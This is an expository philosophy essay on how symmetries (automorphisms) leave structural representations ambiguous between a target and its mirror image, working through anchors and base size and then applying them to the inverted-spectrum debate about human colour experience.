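# Symmetric target domains: when structure cannot distinguish a target from its mirror image

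## What makes a target symmetric, and why can structure then not single it out?

A structural representation is one whose content (what it is about) depends at least partly on relations among its parts matching relations in the thing it represents. The standard example is a map. The dots on a map of Europe stand for cities, but a traveller going from Paris to Berlin also relies on the distances and connections between the dots matching those between the cities. Swoyer's *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (1991) gave the idea a general form, in which shared structure lets us draw conclusions about a thing by reasoning about its representation. Philosophers have since applied the idea to brain states and, more recently, to artificial neural networks.

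Symmetric domains are a problem for the idea that shared structure determines what a representation stands for. In such a domain, swapping left with right, or a circle with its reflection, changes none of the relations that the representation matches. The match is therefore just as good if each part stands for the mirror counterpart of the item we took it to stand for, and shared structure alone does not determine which reading is correct.

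### The vocabulary, in a rat's box

The best-known biological candidate for a structural representation is the place cells in the hippocampus, a region of the mammalian brain. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes each cell as most active when the animal is in one particular location, with cells for adjacent locations strongly exciting each other. The pattern of co-activation among the cells therefore matches the pattern of nearness among the places, and on several models of route planning the brain uses this match to find the shortest way to a goal. The cells are the vehicle, which is the internal state or set of states that represents something. The target is the domain that the vehicle represents, or an item in that domain, which here means the floor of the box or one spot on it.

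To keep the numbers small, take four cells and four places, the corners of a square box. The only relation among the places is being next to each other along a wall, and the only relation among the cells is mutual excitation. (In a real rat each cell also responds to its own place, which is a further tie between cell and place. Leave it out for the moment.) An assignment pairs each part of the vehicle with one item of the target domain, and four cells and four corners allow 24 one-to-one assignments. An isomorphism is a one-to-one assignment that preserves every relation in both directions. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, takes the central condition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Write V for the relation among the vehicles, H for the relation among the target items and f for the assignment; then

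V(v, w) holds if and only if H(f(v), f(w)) holds, for all vehicles v and w.

In the box this means that two cells excite each other exactly when their corners share a wall. Eight of the 24 assignments pass.

The condition has no definite meaning until someone lists the relations. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, illustrates this with numbers. The whole numbers and the fractions are isomorphic as bare sets, because they can be paired one to one with none left over. They are not isomorphic as ordered sets, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions, but there is no whole number between 2 and 3.

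An automorphism is an isomorphism from a structure to itself. A quarter turn of the square box is an automorphism because it moves each corner to where the next one was, and corners that shared a wall still share one. The box has eight automorphisms: four rotations, including the one that moves nothing, and four reflections. An automorphism is nontrivial if it moves at least one item. The orbit of an item is the set of items that automorphisms can carry it to, so all four corners of the box form a single orbit.

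If we now cut a door beside the north-west corner and count it as a fifth place, next to that corner only, the rotations are no longer automorphisms. The only nontrivial automorphism left is the reflection that swaps the north-east and south-west corners. Those two corners still share an orbit, while every other place has its own. If we then hang a water bottle on the east wall, next to both corners there, the north-east corner has a neighbour that the south-west corner lacks, so this reflection fails too. The box is now rigid, meaning that its only automorphism leaves every item where it is.

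### Why every symmetry brings a rival

Let f be an isomorphism from the vehicle to the target, and let g be an automorphism of the target. Write g∘f, "g after f", for the assignment that takes a vehicle v first to f(v) and then on to g(f(v)). This assignment is also an isomorphism:

1. It is one-to-one and leaves out no item of the target, because the same is true of f and of g.
2. V(v, w) holds if and only if H(f(v), f(w)) holds, because f is an isomorphism.
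3. H(f(v), f(w)) holds if and only if H(g(f(v)), g(f(w))) holds, because g is an automorphism.
4. Hence V(v, w) holds if and only if H(g(f(v)), g(f(w))) holds, which is the condition for g∘f.

The same steps go through for relations among three or more items, and for any number of relations at once.

There are no further rivals. If f and f′ are two isomorphisms from the same vehicle to the same target, then following f backward from the target to the vehicle and f′ forward again maps the target onto itself and preserves H. This round trip is therefore an automorphism, and f′ is f followed by that automorphism. Different automorphisms also give different assignments. So if one isomorphism exists, there are exactly as many equally good assignments as there are automorphisms of the target: eight for the bare box, two with the door, and one with the door and the bottle.

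The rivals are "equally good" in the strict sense that each preserves every relation on the list, so a more accurate map of the same relations does not help choose between them. Physical differences among the cells, such as size or position in the tissue, do not help either if they correspond to no relation in the target. Many authors, including Artiga and Shea, use a looser notion, homomorphism, which lets two vehicles stand for the same item. The proof still works, but the automorphisms then give only the minimum number of rivals.

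What structure can settle depends on the choice of relation. Suppose five cells represent five towns along a straight road, and the only relation is "between". Of the 120 one-to-one assignments, two are isomorphisms. The end towns are the only ones that lie between no other two, so an automorphism must either leave both in place or swap them. Either choice determines where the remaining towns go, because "between" fixes their order from a given end. The only automorphisms are therefore the identity and the reversal. Both leave the middle town in place, so it is alone in its orbit and structure settles which cell stands for it. For the other cells, structure settles only something weaker, for instance that a cell stands for a town second from one of the ends. We can call this orbit-level content, the part of an assignment's content that every automorphism leaves unchanged.

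If "between" is replaced with "further west than", which behaves like "less than" among numbers, only one assignment remains. The westernmost town has to stay westernmost, the next has to stay next, and so on. The reversal fails because it turns west into east. This argument works for any finite line because there is always a first town to start from. The counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are infinite but still rigid under "less than", since 0 must stay at the bottom. If the negative whole numbers are included, there are infinitely many assignments, because adding the same whole number to every number preserves the order.

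Even the single assignment for "further west than" depends on stipulating that the relation among the cells corresponds to "further west than" and not to its converse, "further east than". Without that stipulation, the reversed assignment is possible again, with both the towns and the relation reversed. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, makes the general point that two structures often allow several structure-preserving mappings, so one must often also supply some initial correlations before any object or relation has a definite image.

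*Structural Semantics* (Johnson 2002), a review of a book by the philosopher Robert Cummins, examines at length a mechanical example from the book. A toy car called the Autobot drives through a maze while cogwheels on its rear axle pull a card through it. A pin follows a jagged slit in the card and steers the car, so that a bend to the left in the slit produces a left turn. If the card is inserted upside down, the left-hand bends line up with right turns and the car no longer gets through the maze. Johnson observes that the slit and the path are still isomorphic under this mirror-image mapping. Whether they are depends on which relations the mapping must preserve. The mirror mapping preserves them all if they include only which turns go the same way and which go opposite ways, but it fails if they also include "is a left turn" and that has to match "is a left-hand bend".

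Cummins accepts the result and concludes that content grounded in isomorphism is never unique. "Never" is too strong for a single domain with fixed relations, since the rigid box is a counterexample.

*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) includes a case with only two items. Lässig trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, shuffled the output neurons, each of which stands for one digit, and tried to recover the labels from the similarities between the neurons' incoming weights. Other networks with known labels served as the reference. With only two neurons, the procedure was right half the time, the same as guessing. Two neurons have only one similarity between them, and it is the same in both directions, so swapping them changes nothing that the procedure could use.

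### Three problems that look similar

A domain other than the target may have the same structure. In an example from Williams, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, and a theory of content needs a reason to exclude the asteroids. Johnson thinks this is the more serious worry and distinguishes it from the case of several mappings between the same two structures. Excluding the asteroids would not help with the five towns, because both assignments there stay within one domain.

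The mathematician Max Newman raised another difficulty in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the external world. Newman argued that any collection of things can be organised to have a given structure, provided it has the right number of members. Kleiner's *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* presents this as a theorem. It holds because a mathematical relation is just a set of ordered pairs (or longer tuples), and one can always put together whichever pairs the structure requires. If relations can be chosen this freely, all 120 assignments of cells to towns qualify, because a suitable relation can be constructed for each.

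Isaac answers that claims of isomorphism only make sense about relations specified beforehand. We can define a new order on the fractions that matches the order of the whole numbers, but nobody would accept this as showing that the fractions are ordered like the whole numbers. The reply seems right, but it doesn't settle which relations a physical target has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* treats that as an open problem for structural accounts of scientific models, since the same system can have different structures under different descriptions. Even if someone solves it and "between" turns out to be the right relation for the road, two of the 120 assignments remain.

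Neural networks have their own symmetry, which is easy to mistake for a symmetry of the target. Swapping two hidden units (units between input and output) in the same layer, along with all their connection weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. The swap changes which unit does a given job, but it gives no reason to think that the job concerns a different item, because each unit's whole role moves with its connections.

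In the cases that matter here, two or more assignments fit perfectly even though the domain, its relations, and their pairing with relations in the vehicle are all fixed.

### What a theory of content has to add

Most structural theorists do not hold that fit alone fixes content, so the proof does not refute them. Artiga lists many authors, including Swoyer and Shea, who also require the system to use or exploit the correspondence to accomplish some task. Williams adopts the same condition and warns that without it, an account would count any structure as a representation and give it radically indeterminate contents. *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation* (2006) uses structural match to explicate only potential representation, and leaves intentional or causal mechanisms to determine the actual target.

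Cummins is the exception. On Millikan's reading, he takes a representation to be only an isomorph, and what it is meant to fit depends separately on the function of the mechanism that produced it. Millikan objects that this does not make the content of using the isomorph determinate, unless there happens to be only one way to project it onto its target. The objection generalises, because a condition that picks out the right domain or the right relations may still fail to distinguish a town from its mirror counterpart. A theory that adds such a condition has to show that the condition also distinguishes the two.

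One question is whether adding something to structural fit can always remove the ambiguity. This is easy for the road, where linking one of the end cells to one of the end towns, either causally or by naming, rules out the reversed mapping. Such a link is an anchor, and some targets need more than one. It is harder to determine whether anything in a brain or a network supplies these anchors.

When nothing available distinguishes a target from its mirror image, the content of a representation may be either underdetermined or indeterminate. Suppose someone finds a strip of paper with five unlabelled dots on it. If a surveyor drew the dots to stand for five towns, starting from the west, and the finder does not know at which end the surveyor began, the content is underdetermined, because the strip has one content but the evidence does not show which. If someone drew the dots to show the spacing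 of the towns and never had either direction in mind, the content is indeterminate, because there is no fact about direction for the finder to discover. The dots and their spacing are the same in both cases. Johnson leans towards indeterminacy for minds, on the grounds that if a system cannot represent the difference between two mappings, then there is no difference relative to that system.

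## How many extra facts are needed to single out the target?

Tying one end cell to one end town was enough for the road, because the road has only one nontrivial automorphism. Most symmetric targets have more, and a single tie may not exclude them all. We can add another relation that assignments must preserve, which excludes every automorphism that doesn't preserve it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to pick out objects by structure alone, relied on this method. We can also anchor particular items, which excludes every automorphism that moves any of them.

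The base size of a target is the smallest number of items that must be anchored to leave no nontrivial automorphism. A rigid target has base size 0, and the road has base size 1. Sims introduced bases in the early 1970s to compute with permutation groups, according to *Simple groups, fixed point ratios and applications* (2017). Cameron notes that others have rediscovered the idea many times, and that base size is also called the fixing number, determining number and rigidity index.

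Boutin (2006), in *Identifying Graph Automorphisms Using Determining Sets*, introduces the problem as a game show. The host shows the contestant a graph (a set of points, some joined by lines) and has in mind one of its automorphisms (rearrangements of the points that preserve which pairs are joined). The contestant may ask where the automorphism sends certain points, and must then work out where it sends the rest. Fewer questions earn a bigger prize. Boutin proves that the chosen points suffice exactly when the only automorphism that leaves all of them in place is the one that moves no points at all.

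The same reasoning applies to assignments. Let f and f′ be isomorphisms that agree on the anchored cells. Then f′ is f followed by some automorphism g, and g fixes every anchored item. If only the identity fixes all of them, f and f′ are the same assignment.

### The compass

One example has four cells and the four compass points, with the relations "adjacent" (north and east, for instance) and "opposite". This is the rat's bare box again, and it has eight automorphisms.

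| Automorphism | N, E, S, W go to | Points left in place | Preserves "next clockwise"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | N, E, S, W | all | yes |
| Quarter turn | E, S, W, N | none | yes |
| Half turn | S, W, N, E | none | yes |
| Three-quarter turn | W, N, E, S | none | yes |
| Reflection in the north–south line | N, W, S, E | N, S | no |
| Reflection in the east–west line | S, E, N, W | E, W | no |
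| Reflection swapping N with E, S with W | E, N, W, S | none | no |
| Reflection swapping N with W, S with E | W, S, E, N | none | no |

Tying one cell to north rules out the six of the eight automorphisms that move north, leaving only the identity and the reflection in the north–south line. The cell opposite the anchored one must then stand for south, but either of the other two could stand for east. Tying a second cell to south rules out nothing more, because the reflection also leaves south in place, but tying it to east or west rules out the reflection. The base size is therefore two, and the two anchored points must be adjacent.

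None of the four reflections preserves the relation "next clockwise", so adding it leaves only the four rotations. Every rotation except the identity moves all four points, so one anchor is enough.

The new relation replaces the second anchor. Immanuel Kant describes the same situation in his 1786 essay *Was heißt: sich im Denken orientieren?* ("What Does It Mean to Orient Oneself in Thinking?"). Someone who sees the sun at noon knows which way south is, and so has one anchor. To find east and west, this person must also know whether west lies to the right or the left of south, and Kant holds that only a felt difference between the two hands can supply this. He imagines a miracle in which the constellations keep their shapes and relative positions, but everything that was in the east is now in the west. No one would see any change the next night, and an astronomer who relied on sight alone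 would lose all bearings.

### Rings, loose items and space

Consider a ring of n points, with n at least 3, whose only relation is being neighbours. An automorphism can send a given point to any of n places. It must then send one of that point's neighbours to one of the two places next door, and after that every other point has only one place to go. So there are 2n automorphisms, which makes 24 for the hour marks on a clock face without numerals. (The numbers of arithmetic modulo n also form a ring, but the automorphisms of modular addition have to preserve sums, not neighbours, and they are different.)

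If we tie a cell to 12 o'clock, one reflection remains, which swaps 1 with 11, 2 with 10 and so on. It leaves 6 in place, so a second anchor excludes the reflection at any hour except 6. Boutin states the general result that any two points suffice if they are not opposite each other, and that one point never does. On a ring with an odd number of points, no point has an exact opposite, so any two suffice.

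One way to check a choice of anchors is to count the steps from each anchor to every hour. The hours 1 and 11 are both one step from 12 and five from 6, so distances from anchors at 12 and 6 don't distinguish them. Anchors at 12 and 1 give every hour a different pair of distances. Boutin proves that anchors suffice if they give every item a different list of distances. Anchors can also suffice when two items share a list, as in Boutin's example with ten points and three anchors.

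An anchor has to tie a particular cell to a particular item. The textbook section *Automorphisms of graphs* considers identical keys on a ring, some of which get coloured covers. With six or more keys, one or two covers of the same colour always leave a reflection, and it takes three to exclude them all. Two anchors can exclude every reflection because we know which anchor is which. If we knew only that two cells stand for 12 and 1 in some order, the reflection that swaps 12 and 1 would still be possible.

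The number of anchors needed depends only loosely on the number of automorphisms. A ring of a thousand points with "next clockwise" has a thousand automorphisms and needs one anchor. Five items related only by being different have 120 automorphisms and need four anchors, since the fifth item follows by elimination. Boutin still derives a lower bound from the number of automorphisms. If automorphisms can carry each item to at most s places, then r anchored items have at most s^r possible combinations of destinations. When the anchors are sufficient, each automorphism sends them to a different combination, so s^r must be at least the number of automorphisms. For the compass without "next clockwise", s is 4 and there are eight automorphisms, so one anchor cannot be enough.

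Three-dimensional space has infinitely many symmetries about a fixed origin, and three anchors exclude all of them except the identity. The symmetries are the mappings that keep the origin in place and preserve all distances, that is, rotations, reflections and combinations of the two. They are usually called the orthogonal group O(3) (Scholz 2015, *Weyl's search for a difference between 'physical' and 'mathematical' automorphisms*). Anchoring one direction, say towards the pole star, leaves every rotation about that axis and every reflection in a plane that contains it. These mappings are linear (they carry sums of vectors to sums), so any mapping that also fixes a second direction, not along the same line, fixes the whole plane containing both. Only the identity and the reflection in that plane do this, and anchoring a third direction, pointing out of the plane, excludes the reflection.

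The count matches a general rule in *Determining sets and determining numbers of finite groups* (2018) that the smallest sufficient set in a linear space is a basis, so its size equals the dimension. If the relations already distinguish left-handed from right-handed arrangements, no reflection is an automorphism and two directions are enough. That is one fewer anchor, the same reduction that "next clockwise" gave on the compass.

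### Wasted anchors

The anchors at south and at 6 o'clock are wasted for the same reason. Suppose an anchor ties cell v to item a, so that f(v) = a, and let g be an automorphism that leaves a in place. Then the rival assignment g∘f also satisfies the anchor, because g(f(v)) = g(a) = a. More anchors don't help if g leaves their items in place too. For example, if ten thousand anchored directions all lie in one plane, they still don't rule out the reflection in that plane.

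Base size is therefore the number of anchors needed if someone chooses them well. Nobody chooses the causal links between an animal's brain and its surroundings for this purpose, so a stricter number is also useful. *On The Fixed Number of Graphs* (2015) defines the fixed number as the smallest k for which every set of k items suffices. It is two for the five towns, because the middle town alone does not exclude the reversal, and one for six towns, because the reversal moves them all. The clock face has base size two but fixed number three, because a reflection can leave two hours in place but no more. No number is large enough for three-dimensional space.

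### What structure fixes without an anchor

On the road, structure fixed the orbit of each cell's town without any anchor. On the compass, knowing the orbit does not narrow down the point, because all four points share one orbit. Pairs are more informative, because the eight automorphisms sort the 16 ordered pairs of compass points into three orbits: four pairs of a point with itself, eight adjacent pairs and four opposite pairs.

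If f sends the cells v and w to the pair (f(v), f(w)), a rival sends them to (g(f(v)), g(f(w))), which by definition lies in the same orbit. All eight assignments therefore agree on whether two cells stand for adjacent or opposite points, though they disagree about which point each cell stands for. Adding "next clockwise" gives four orbits of four pairs each, and the remaining assignments also agree on how many clockwise steps lead from one point to the other. Turning the whole compass, as researchers have done in tests of language models, preserves all these relations.

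So a relation between two items can be determinate even when neither item is. The orbit of a pair can also carry more information than the orbits of its two members. On the five-town road, suppose one cell stands for an end town and another for a town second from an end. The two towns could be neighbours or three steps apart, and the orbit of the pair determines which. Scholz reports that the mathematician Hermann Weyl counted a relation as objective if every automorphism preserves it.

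Button (2014) shows in *Grades of Discrimination* that if two items are in the same orbit, meaning that a symmetry carries one to the other, they satisfy exactly the same formulas in the language of the listed relations. In a finite structure, if no symmetry connects two items, some formula is true of one and false of the other. Infinite structures can lack such a formula. Button's example has two clusters, one countably infinite and the other uncountable, with every item joined to all the others in its own cluster. No symmetry carries an item from one cluster to the other, yet no first-order formula (one that generalises only over items) is true of an item in one and false of an item in the other.

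Two items can be in the same orbit even if no symmetry swaps them. If the listed relations include "next clockwise", a quarter turn takes north to east, but no rotation swaps the two. Button makes the same point with a small directed graph.

### Does more structure always help?

A rich enough structure may need no anchors. Erdős and Rényi proved that almost every finite graph is rigid, as *Automorphisms of graphs* recounts. But that result is about random graphs, and a compass or a clock face is far more regular.

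Adding a relation never creates new rivals, since it only gives assignments one more condition to meet, but it may not remove any either. "Opposite" was on the compass list from the start and removed no rivals, because two different points are opposite exactly when they are not adjacent, so any mapping that preserves "adjacent" also preserves "opposite". The Beth–Svenonius theorem, which Button discusses, implies that in a finite structure every automorphism preserves a new relation if and only if the old relations can define it. A new relation can therefore exclude a rival only if the old ones cannot define it.

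The representation must also have a counterpart of the new relation. If neighbouring cells excite each other equally in both directions, nothing among the cells corresponds to the clockwise order of the compass points. None of the 24 assignments then matches every relation among the points, though eight still match all the relations that the cells have. If instead each cell excites one neighbour strongly and the other weakly, with the strong links all running the same way round the ring, we can pair the strong links with "next clockwise", and four assignments remain. The door in the rat's box likewise helps only if the rat has a fifth cell for it.

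Even the count of four holds only if strong excitation corresponds to "next clockwise" rather than "next anticlockwise". Without that assumption, the four reflected assignments are possible again, as the reversed one was for the road. The compass card doesn't settle which direction is clockwise either, because the sequence north, east, south, west runs anticlockwise when seen from below. Calling a direction clockwise therefore requires an orientation of the plane, which is a choice of one direction of turning as the standard.

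We can't avoid that choice by using a relation that needs no standard, such as "the turn from a to b goes the same way round as the turn from c to d". A reflection reverses every turn at once, so all eight automorphisms preserve this relation and it excludes none of them. The same problem arose with the toy car in the maze.

On Scholz's account, Weyl found this pattern in space as a whole. Two figures are congruent here if a rigid motion, made up of rotations and shifts but no reflections, carries one onto the other. A left hand is therefore congruent to other left hands but never to a right hand. Reflections still preserve congruence. Suppose the motion T carries figure A onto figure B, and C is a reflection. Undoing C, applying T and then applying C again carries the mirror image of A onto the mirror image of B. This combined mapping is itself a rigid motion, because the two reversals of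 handedness cancel, so the mirror images are congruent too. Congruence thus sorts hands into two kinds but doesn't determine which kind is the left.

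## Could human colours be swapped without changing their relations?

In 1689 the philosopher John Locke imagined that a violet gave one person the colour experience that a marigold gave another, and vice versa. Both people had learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and both could tell the flowers apart. Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference, because one person's mind cannot pass into another's body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* notes that in this story the two people have differed since birth, they speak the same language, and nothing in their behaviour reveals the difference.

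The proof about rival assignments applies both to the question of what the states of the rat's cells stand for and to Locke's question of what an experience is like. If the two people agree in every judgement about which colours are alike, which are mixtures and which are lighter, their pairings of surface colours with experiences preserve the same relations and can differ only by an automorphism. Locke's exchange, extended to all colours, therefore requires colour space to have a nontrivial automorphism. Lyre (2022) states this requirement in the same terms in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*.

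### From the rainbow to the colour solid

Colour scientists can check whether such an automorphism exists. In *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, a chapter based on a 1999 article, Palmer does this by adding one relation at a time.

Palmer begins with similarity. People with normal colour vision agree that red is more like orange than like green, and many such judgements together arrange the hues in a circle. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* explains that purple closes the circle because it resembles both red and blue, and so connects the two ends of the visible spectrum. If similarity is the only relation, every rotation of the circle and every reflection across a diameter is an automorphism. One reflection reverses the rainbow, exchanging red with purple, orange with blue, and yellow with cyan. Someone with reversed experiences would still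 say that red is more like orange than like green, but would experience those three colours as we experience purple, blue and chartreuse (a yellowish green).

Reversing the rainbow does not preserve relations of composition. Orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, and purple like a mixture of red and blue, but one shade each of red, yellow, green and blue looks unmixed. Colour scientists call these four the unique hues. A person with a reversed rainbow would experience pure red when looking at things that everyone calls purple. If we asked this person to point out the unmixed colours, they would pick orange, purple, cyan and chartreuse, and we would discover the reversal.

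Eight automorphisms of the hue circle map unique hues to unique hues, including the one that leaves every hue in place. They are the same as the eight automorphisms of the compass, with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue.

Colours also differ in lightness and in saturation (how vivid the hue is), so a fuller map of them is a three-dimensional solid, with white at the top, black at the bottom, and the most saturated colours furthest from the central axis. The solid is lopsided because the most saturated yellows are much lighter than the most saturated blues. Someone whose experiences of yellow and blue had traded places would call a blueberry lighter than a lemon, unless black and white had traded places too. Swapping black and white would not hide a quarter turn of the hue circle, which puts yellow and blue where red and green were, because red and green differ much less in lightness.

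Palmer concludes that three exchanges might still escape detection:

- red with green;
- yellow with blue, together with black with white;
- all three pairs at once.

A single anchor could exclude all three exchanges if it fixed a mixed hue. Orange, for example, would become yellowish green, purple or bluish green, depending on the exchange. An anchor at pure red would not exclude the exchange that swaps only yellow with blue and black with white, because that exchange leaves red in place.

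### Would colour words give an exchange away?

Palmer next considers colour categories. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared colour vocabularies across languages and found a small set of basic colour terms, of which English has eleven. Kay and Chad McDaniel later sorted 16 such terms into three types. Six name the primary colours: red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. Six more name overlaps between two primaries, such as orange (red and yellow), brown (black and yellow) and pink (white and red). Each of the last four joins several primaries into one broad category, such as "warm" for red or yellow and "cool" for green or blue.

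If these categories reflect the structure of experience itself, an exchange must turn each category into another on the list. Exchanging red with green fails because it turns orange into yellow-green, purple into blue-green and pink into light green, none of which has a basic term. Palmer works through this case and says that similar contrasts rule out the other two exchanges, which we can check from the same list. Exchanging yellow with blue and black with white comes closer. It swaps orange with purple, and brown with light blue, for which Russian has the term *goluboi*. But it turns pink into dark red, which has no basic term. Exchanging all three pairs swaps "warm" with "cool", but it turns orange into blue-green.

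Palmer is not fully convinced that these differences would show up in behaviour. A person who grew up with words for orange and purple, but none for blue-green, might never find that way of dividing the colours strange. So three exchanges survive if the categories come from experience, and none survives if they don't.

### The isomorphism constraint

Palmer's general conclusion, which he calls the isomorphism constraint, is that behaviour can determine a person's experiences only up to isomorphism. From what people say and do, we can learn that red is more like orange than like green for them, and that one shade of red looks pure. We can also learn that someone with red–green colour blindness has different experiences from someone without it, because the relations among their experiences differ. But on Palmer's view, behaviour cannot show which experiences stand in these relations.

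Two people's colour experiences might also differ in ways that go beyond Locke's case. An automorphism only rearranges experiences that both people share. But another person's colours might all be paler than ours, with a keener sensitivity to small differences that makes up for it. They might be unlike anything we have experienced, or the person might have no colour experiences at all. A rigid colour space would rule out only relation-preserving swaps among the colours we have. It would leave these other possibilities open, just as the structure of a frog's brain states did not exclude a matching pattern of asteroids.

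### How lopsided is the colour solid?

The philosopher C. L. Hardin made much of the case against swapping human colours undetectably, using findings from colour science to argue that people would notice. The best supported asymmetry is that saturated yellow is lighter than saturated blue. Palmer also accepts this asymmetry, which is visible in the shape of the Munsell colour solid, a standard arrangement of colour samples.

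People can also distinguish more hues between red and blue than between yellow and green. An exchange has to be one-to-one, so it cannot match the first range to the second. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, several bluish reds would have to share one yellowish green, and a person with the exchange would fail to tell apart some samples that other people can distinguish. The Munsell circle reflects this difference by spacing red, yellow, green, blue and purple equally, so red and blue are two steps apart, while every other pair of neighbouring unique hues is one step apart.

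Another arrangement, the Natural Color System, spaces the four unique hues equally. This doesn't contradict Munsell, because the Natural Color System places a colour by how much of each unique hue people see in it, not by how many shades they can distinguish. But an argument from unequal steps has to use the relation that Munsell's spacing reflects.

Some colour swaps preserve lightness and others preserve hue steps, but none preserves both. The table checks the seven nontrivial automorphisms of the hue circle, with its unique hues marked, against both criteria. It takes Munsell's steps as given and treats red and green as equally light.

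| Exchange | Preserves lightness? | Preserves hue steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Red with green | yes | no |
| Yellow with blue | only if black and white trade places | no |
| Both pairs (half turn) | only if black and white trade places | no |
| Quarter turn | no | no |
| Three-quarter turn | no | no |
| Red with blue, yellow with green | no | yes |
| Red with yellow, blue with green | no | no |

Palmer thinks that red and green are close enough in lightness for a swap to go unnoticed. Ross, in *Spectrum Inversion*, reports that the philosopher Justin Broackes disagrees. If Broackes is right, red and green can be swapped only if black and white are swapped too, and then yellow and blue must also be swapped. Of Palmer's three exchanges, only the one that swaps all three pairs would remain. MacLaury (1999), in *Asymmetry among Hering primaries thwarts the Inverted spectrum argument*, holds that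 the purest examples of the six primary colours differ in lightness. If so, a person with either pair of hues swapped would reveal it by choosing different best examples on a Munsell chart than other people do.

The dispute is partly about how exact a symmetry has to be. Palmer calls the three symmetries approximate, and an approximate symmetry is not an automorphism. Any reliable difference in lightness between red and green breaks the symmetry that swaps them. It is harder to identify a particular person whose red and green are swapped, because people with normal vision already differ from one another. Sundström (2002), in *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion*, notes that the sample one person picks as pure green looks bluish or yellowish to most others, although each person's choices are fairly consistent. A small asymmetry could therefore make human colour space rigid and still be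 hard to detect amid this variation.

Other asymmetries concern how colours look. Dark yellow is brown, which seems to be a different colour, whereas dark blue is still blue. Pale bluish red is pink and looks quite unlike the vivid colour, while pale greenish yellow still resembles vivid greenish yellow. Red seems warm and blue seems cool. These asymmetries are weaker evidence than those in lightness or hue steps, since brown and pink may stand out partly because we have words for them, and the warmth of red may come from learned associations with temperature.

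An asymmetry also counts only against exchanges that would disturb it. Brown doesn't count against exchanging only red and green, because that leaves yellow and black in place. Lyre mentions that red can become more saturated than yellow, and that people can distinguish more shades of red and green than of yellow and blue. Both facts count against a quarter turn, but none of Palmer's three exchanges puts red in yellow's place.

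Neuroscience supports the general layout of colour space more clearly than its asymmetry. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* describes perceived colour differences as lying along red–green and blue–yellow axes, with matching structure in the visual cortex. Evidence for these axes does not show that the two ends of each axis differ, so the case against a swap still depends on measurements of lightness and of distinguishable hues.

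### Can a larger exchange repair a smaller one?

Palmer made the exchange of yellow with blue work by exchanging black with white as well. Defenders of Locke can try the same method on other asymmetries. Sundström argues that it works better for relations between colours and other things than for relations among the colours themselves. Nothing could look orange as it now does without looking like a mixture, so a person who had that experience when looking at a ripe tomato would see the tomato's colour as mixed. Warmth may be less essential to how a colour looks. If red and green were swapped, warmth and coolness might be swapped too, and everyone would still agree that tomatoes have a warm colour.

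Broackes argues that black and white cannot trade places, because they are connected differently with illumination, shadow and visibility. When a lamp dims, everything in the room looks darker until nothing is visible. To someone with black and white exchanged, the room would look whiter and whiter until nothing was visible. The argument also counts against a simpler example from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who thought it easy to imagine a creature that sees only black, white and greys. If the dark end of the scale of greys has a special connection with the absence of light, turning the scale upside down is not the perfect symmetry it appears to be.

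Lyre makes a similar argument about the senses as a whole. Dark objects absorb heat better than light ones, so exchanging dark with light would make colour vision conflict with the other senses. This example seems weaker than the blueberry and the lemon. Someone born with the exchange would learn that things with a certain look get hot in the sun, and would call those things dark, as everyone else does. The lemon is different because the person compares the lightness of two experiences directly, without relying on learned associations. Broackes's argument has the same problem as Lyre's unless the connection with darkness is part of what it is to look black, rather than something everyone learns.

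### Does a symmetry make an exchange possible?

Even if colour space had a perfect symmetry, it would not follow that two people could have swapped colour experiences. *An externalist approach to understanding color experience* (1999), a commentary on Palmer, objects that this inference assumes phenomenal internalism, the view that what an experience is like depends only on physical facts inside the perceiver. Phenomenal externalists hold that it also depends on the object, for instance on how a tomato's surface reflects light. If they are right, two people looking at the same tomato could have the same kind of experience even if their internal states were the reverse of each other and the relations among the colours were perfectly symmetric.

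The disagreement affects how we interpret an exchange that may already exist. Two types of light-sensitive cell in the eye, the medium- and long-wavelength cones, normally contain different pigments, and the visual system distinguishes red from green by comparing their outputs. In one inherited form of red–green colour blindness, both types contain the medium-wavelength pigment, and in another, both contain the long-wavelength pigment. Palmer reasons that a person with the genes for both forms would have the two pigments swapped, and so would have red and green experiences exchanged. He thinks that such people should exist and that, if they do, the failure to find any shows how hard the exchange is to detect. However, we would also expect to find none if no such people existed.

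Ross grants that people with switched pigments are biologically plausible, but denies that biology alone shows their experiences are swapped. That conclusion also requires internalism, which colour science has not established. Ross acknowledges that externalists still have to explain how a surface helps to make an experience feel red rather than green.

### Could another creature have a symmetric colour space?

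Suppose the measurements do show that no exchange is possible for humans. Shoemaker and the philosopher Ned Block reply that the asymmetries are contingent features of our visual system, and so may tell us little about the nature of colour experience. Block suggests that there could be people who see much as we do but find it as natural to name light green as to name light red. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionalist reply 1*, explains that philosophers use Locke's case to test whether what an experience is like depends only on some other set of facts, such as the functions of the perceiver's inner states. Even an imaginary creature with a symmetric colour space would raise that question just as well as a human would.

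Lyre concedes that the laws of nature alone do not rule out a symmetric colour space, and he relies on the links between the senses to rule out a swap within it. His opponents can still say that an experience has its quality independently of its relations, so the quality might vary while every relation stayed the same. Lyre admits that he cannot rule this out as a metaphysical possibility, but he rejects it as excessive metaphysics. On his structuralist view, an experience's place in the whole space makes it the experience it is, so experiences cannot differ in quality if all their relations are the same. This view does not follow from the measured asymmetries.

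Kalderon and Hilbert (2000) make the stronger claim in *Color and the Inverted Spectrum* that every possible version of the inverted spectrum argument is unsound. They hold that an experience can have a character of its own only if the space it belongs to is asymmetrical. Measurements of human vision cannot establish this. Showing that our colour space is rigid would settle which of our colours occupies which place, but another creature's colour space might still be symmetric. Kalderon and Hilbert therefore need a separate argument that a creature whose colour space lacked asymmetries could not have distinct colour experiences at all.

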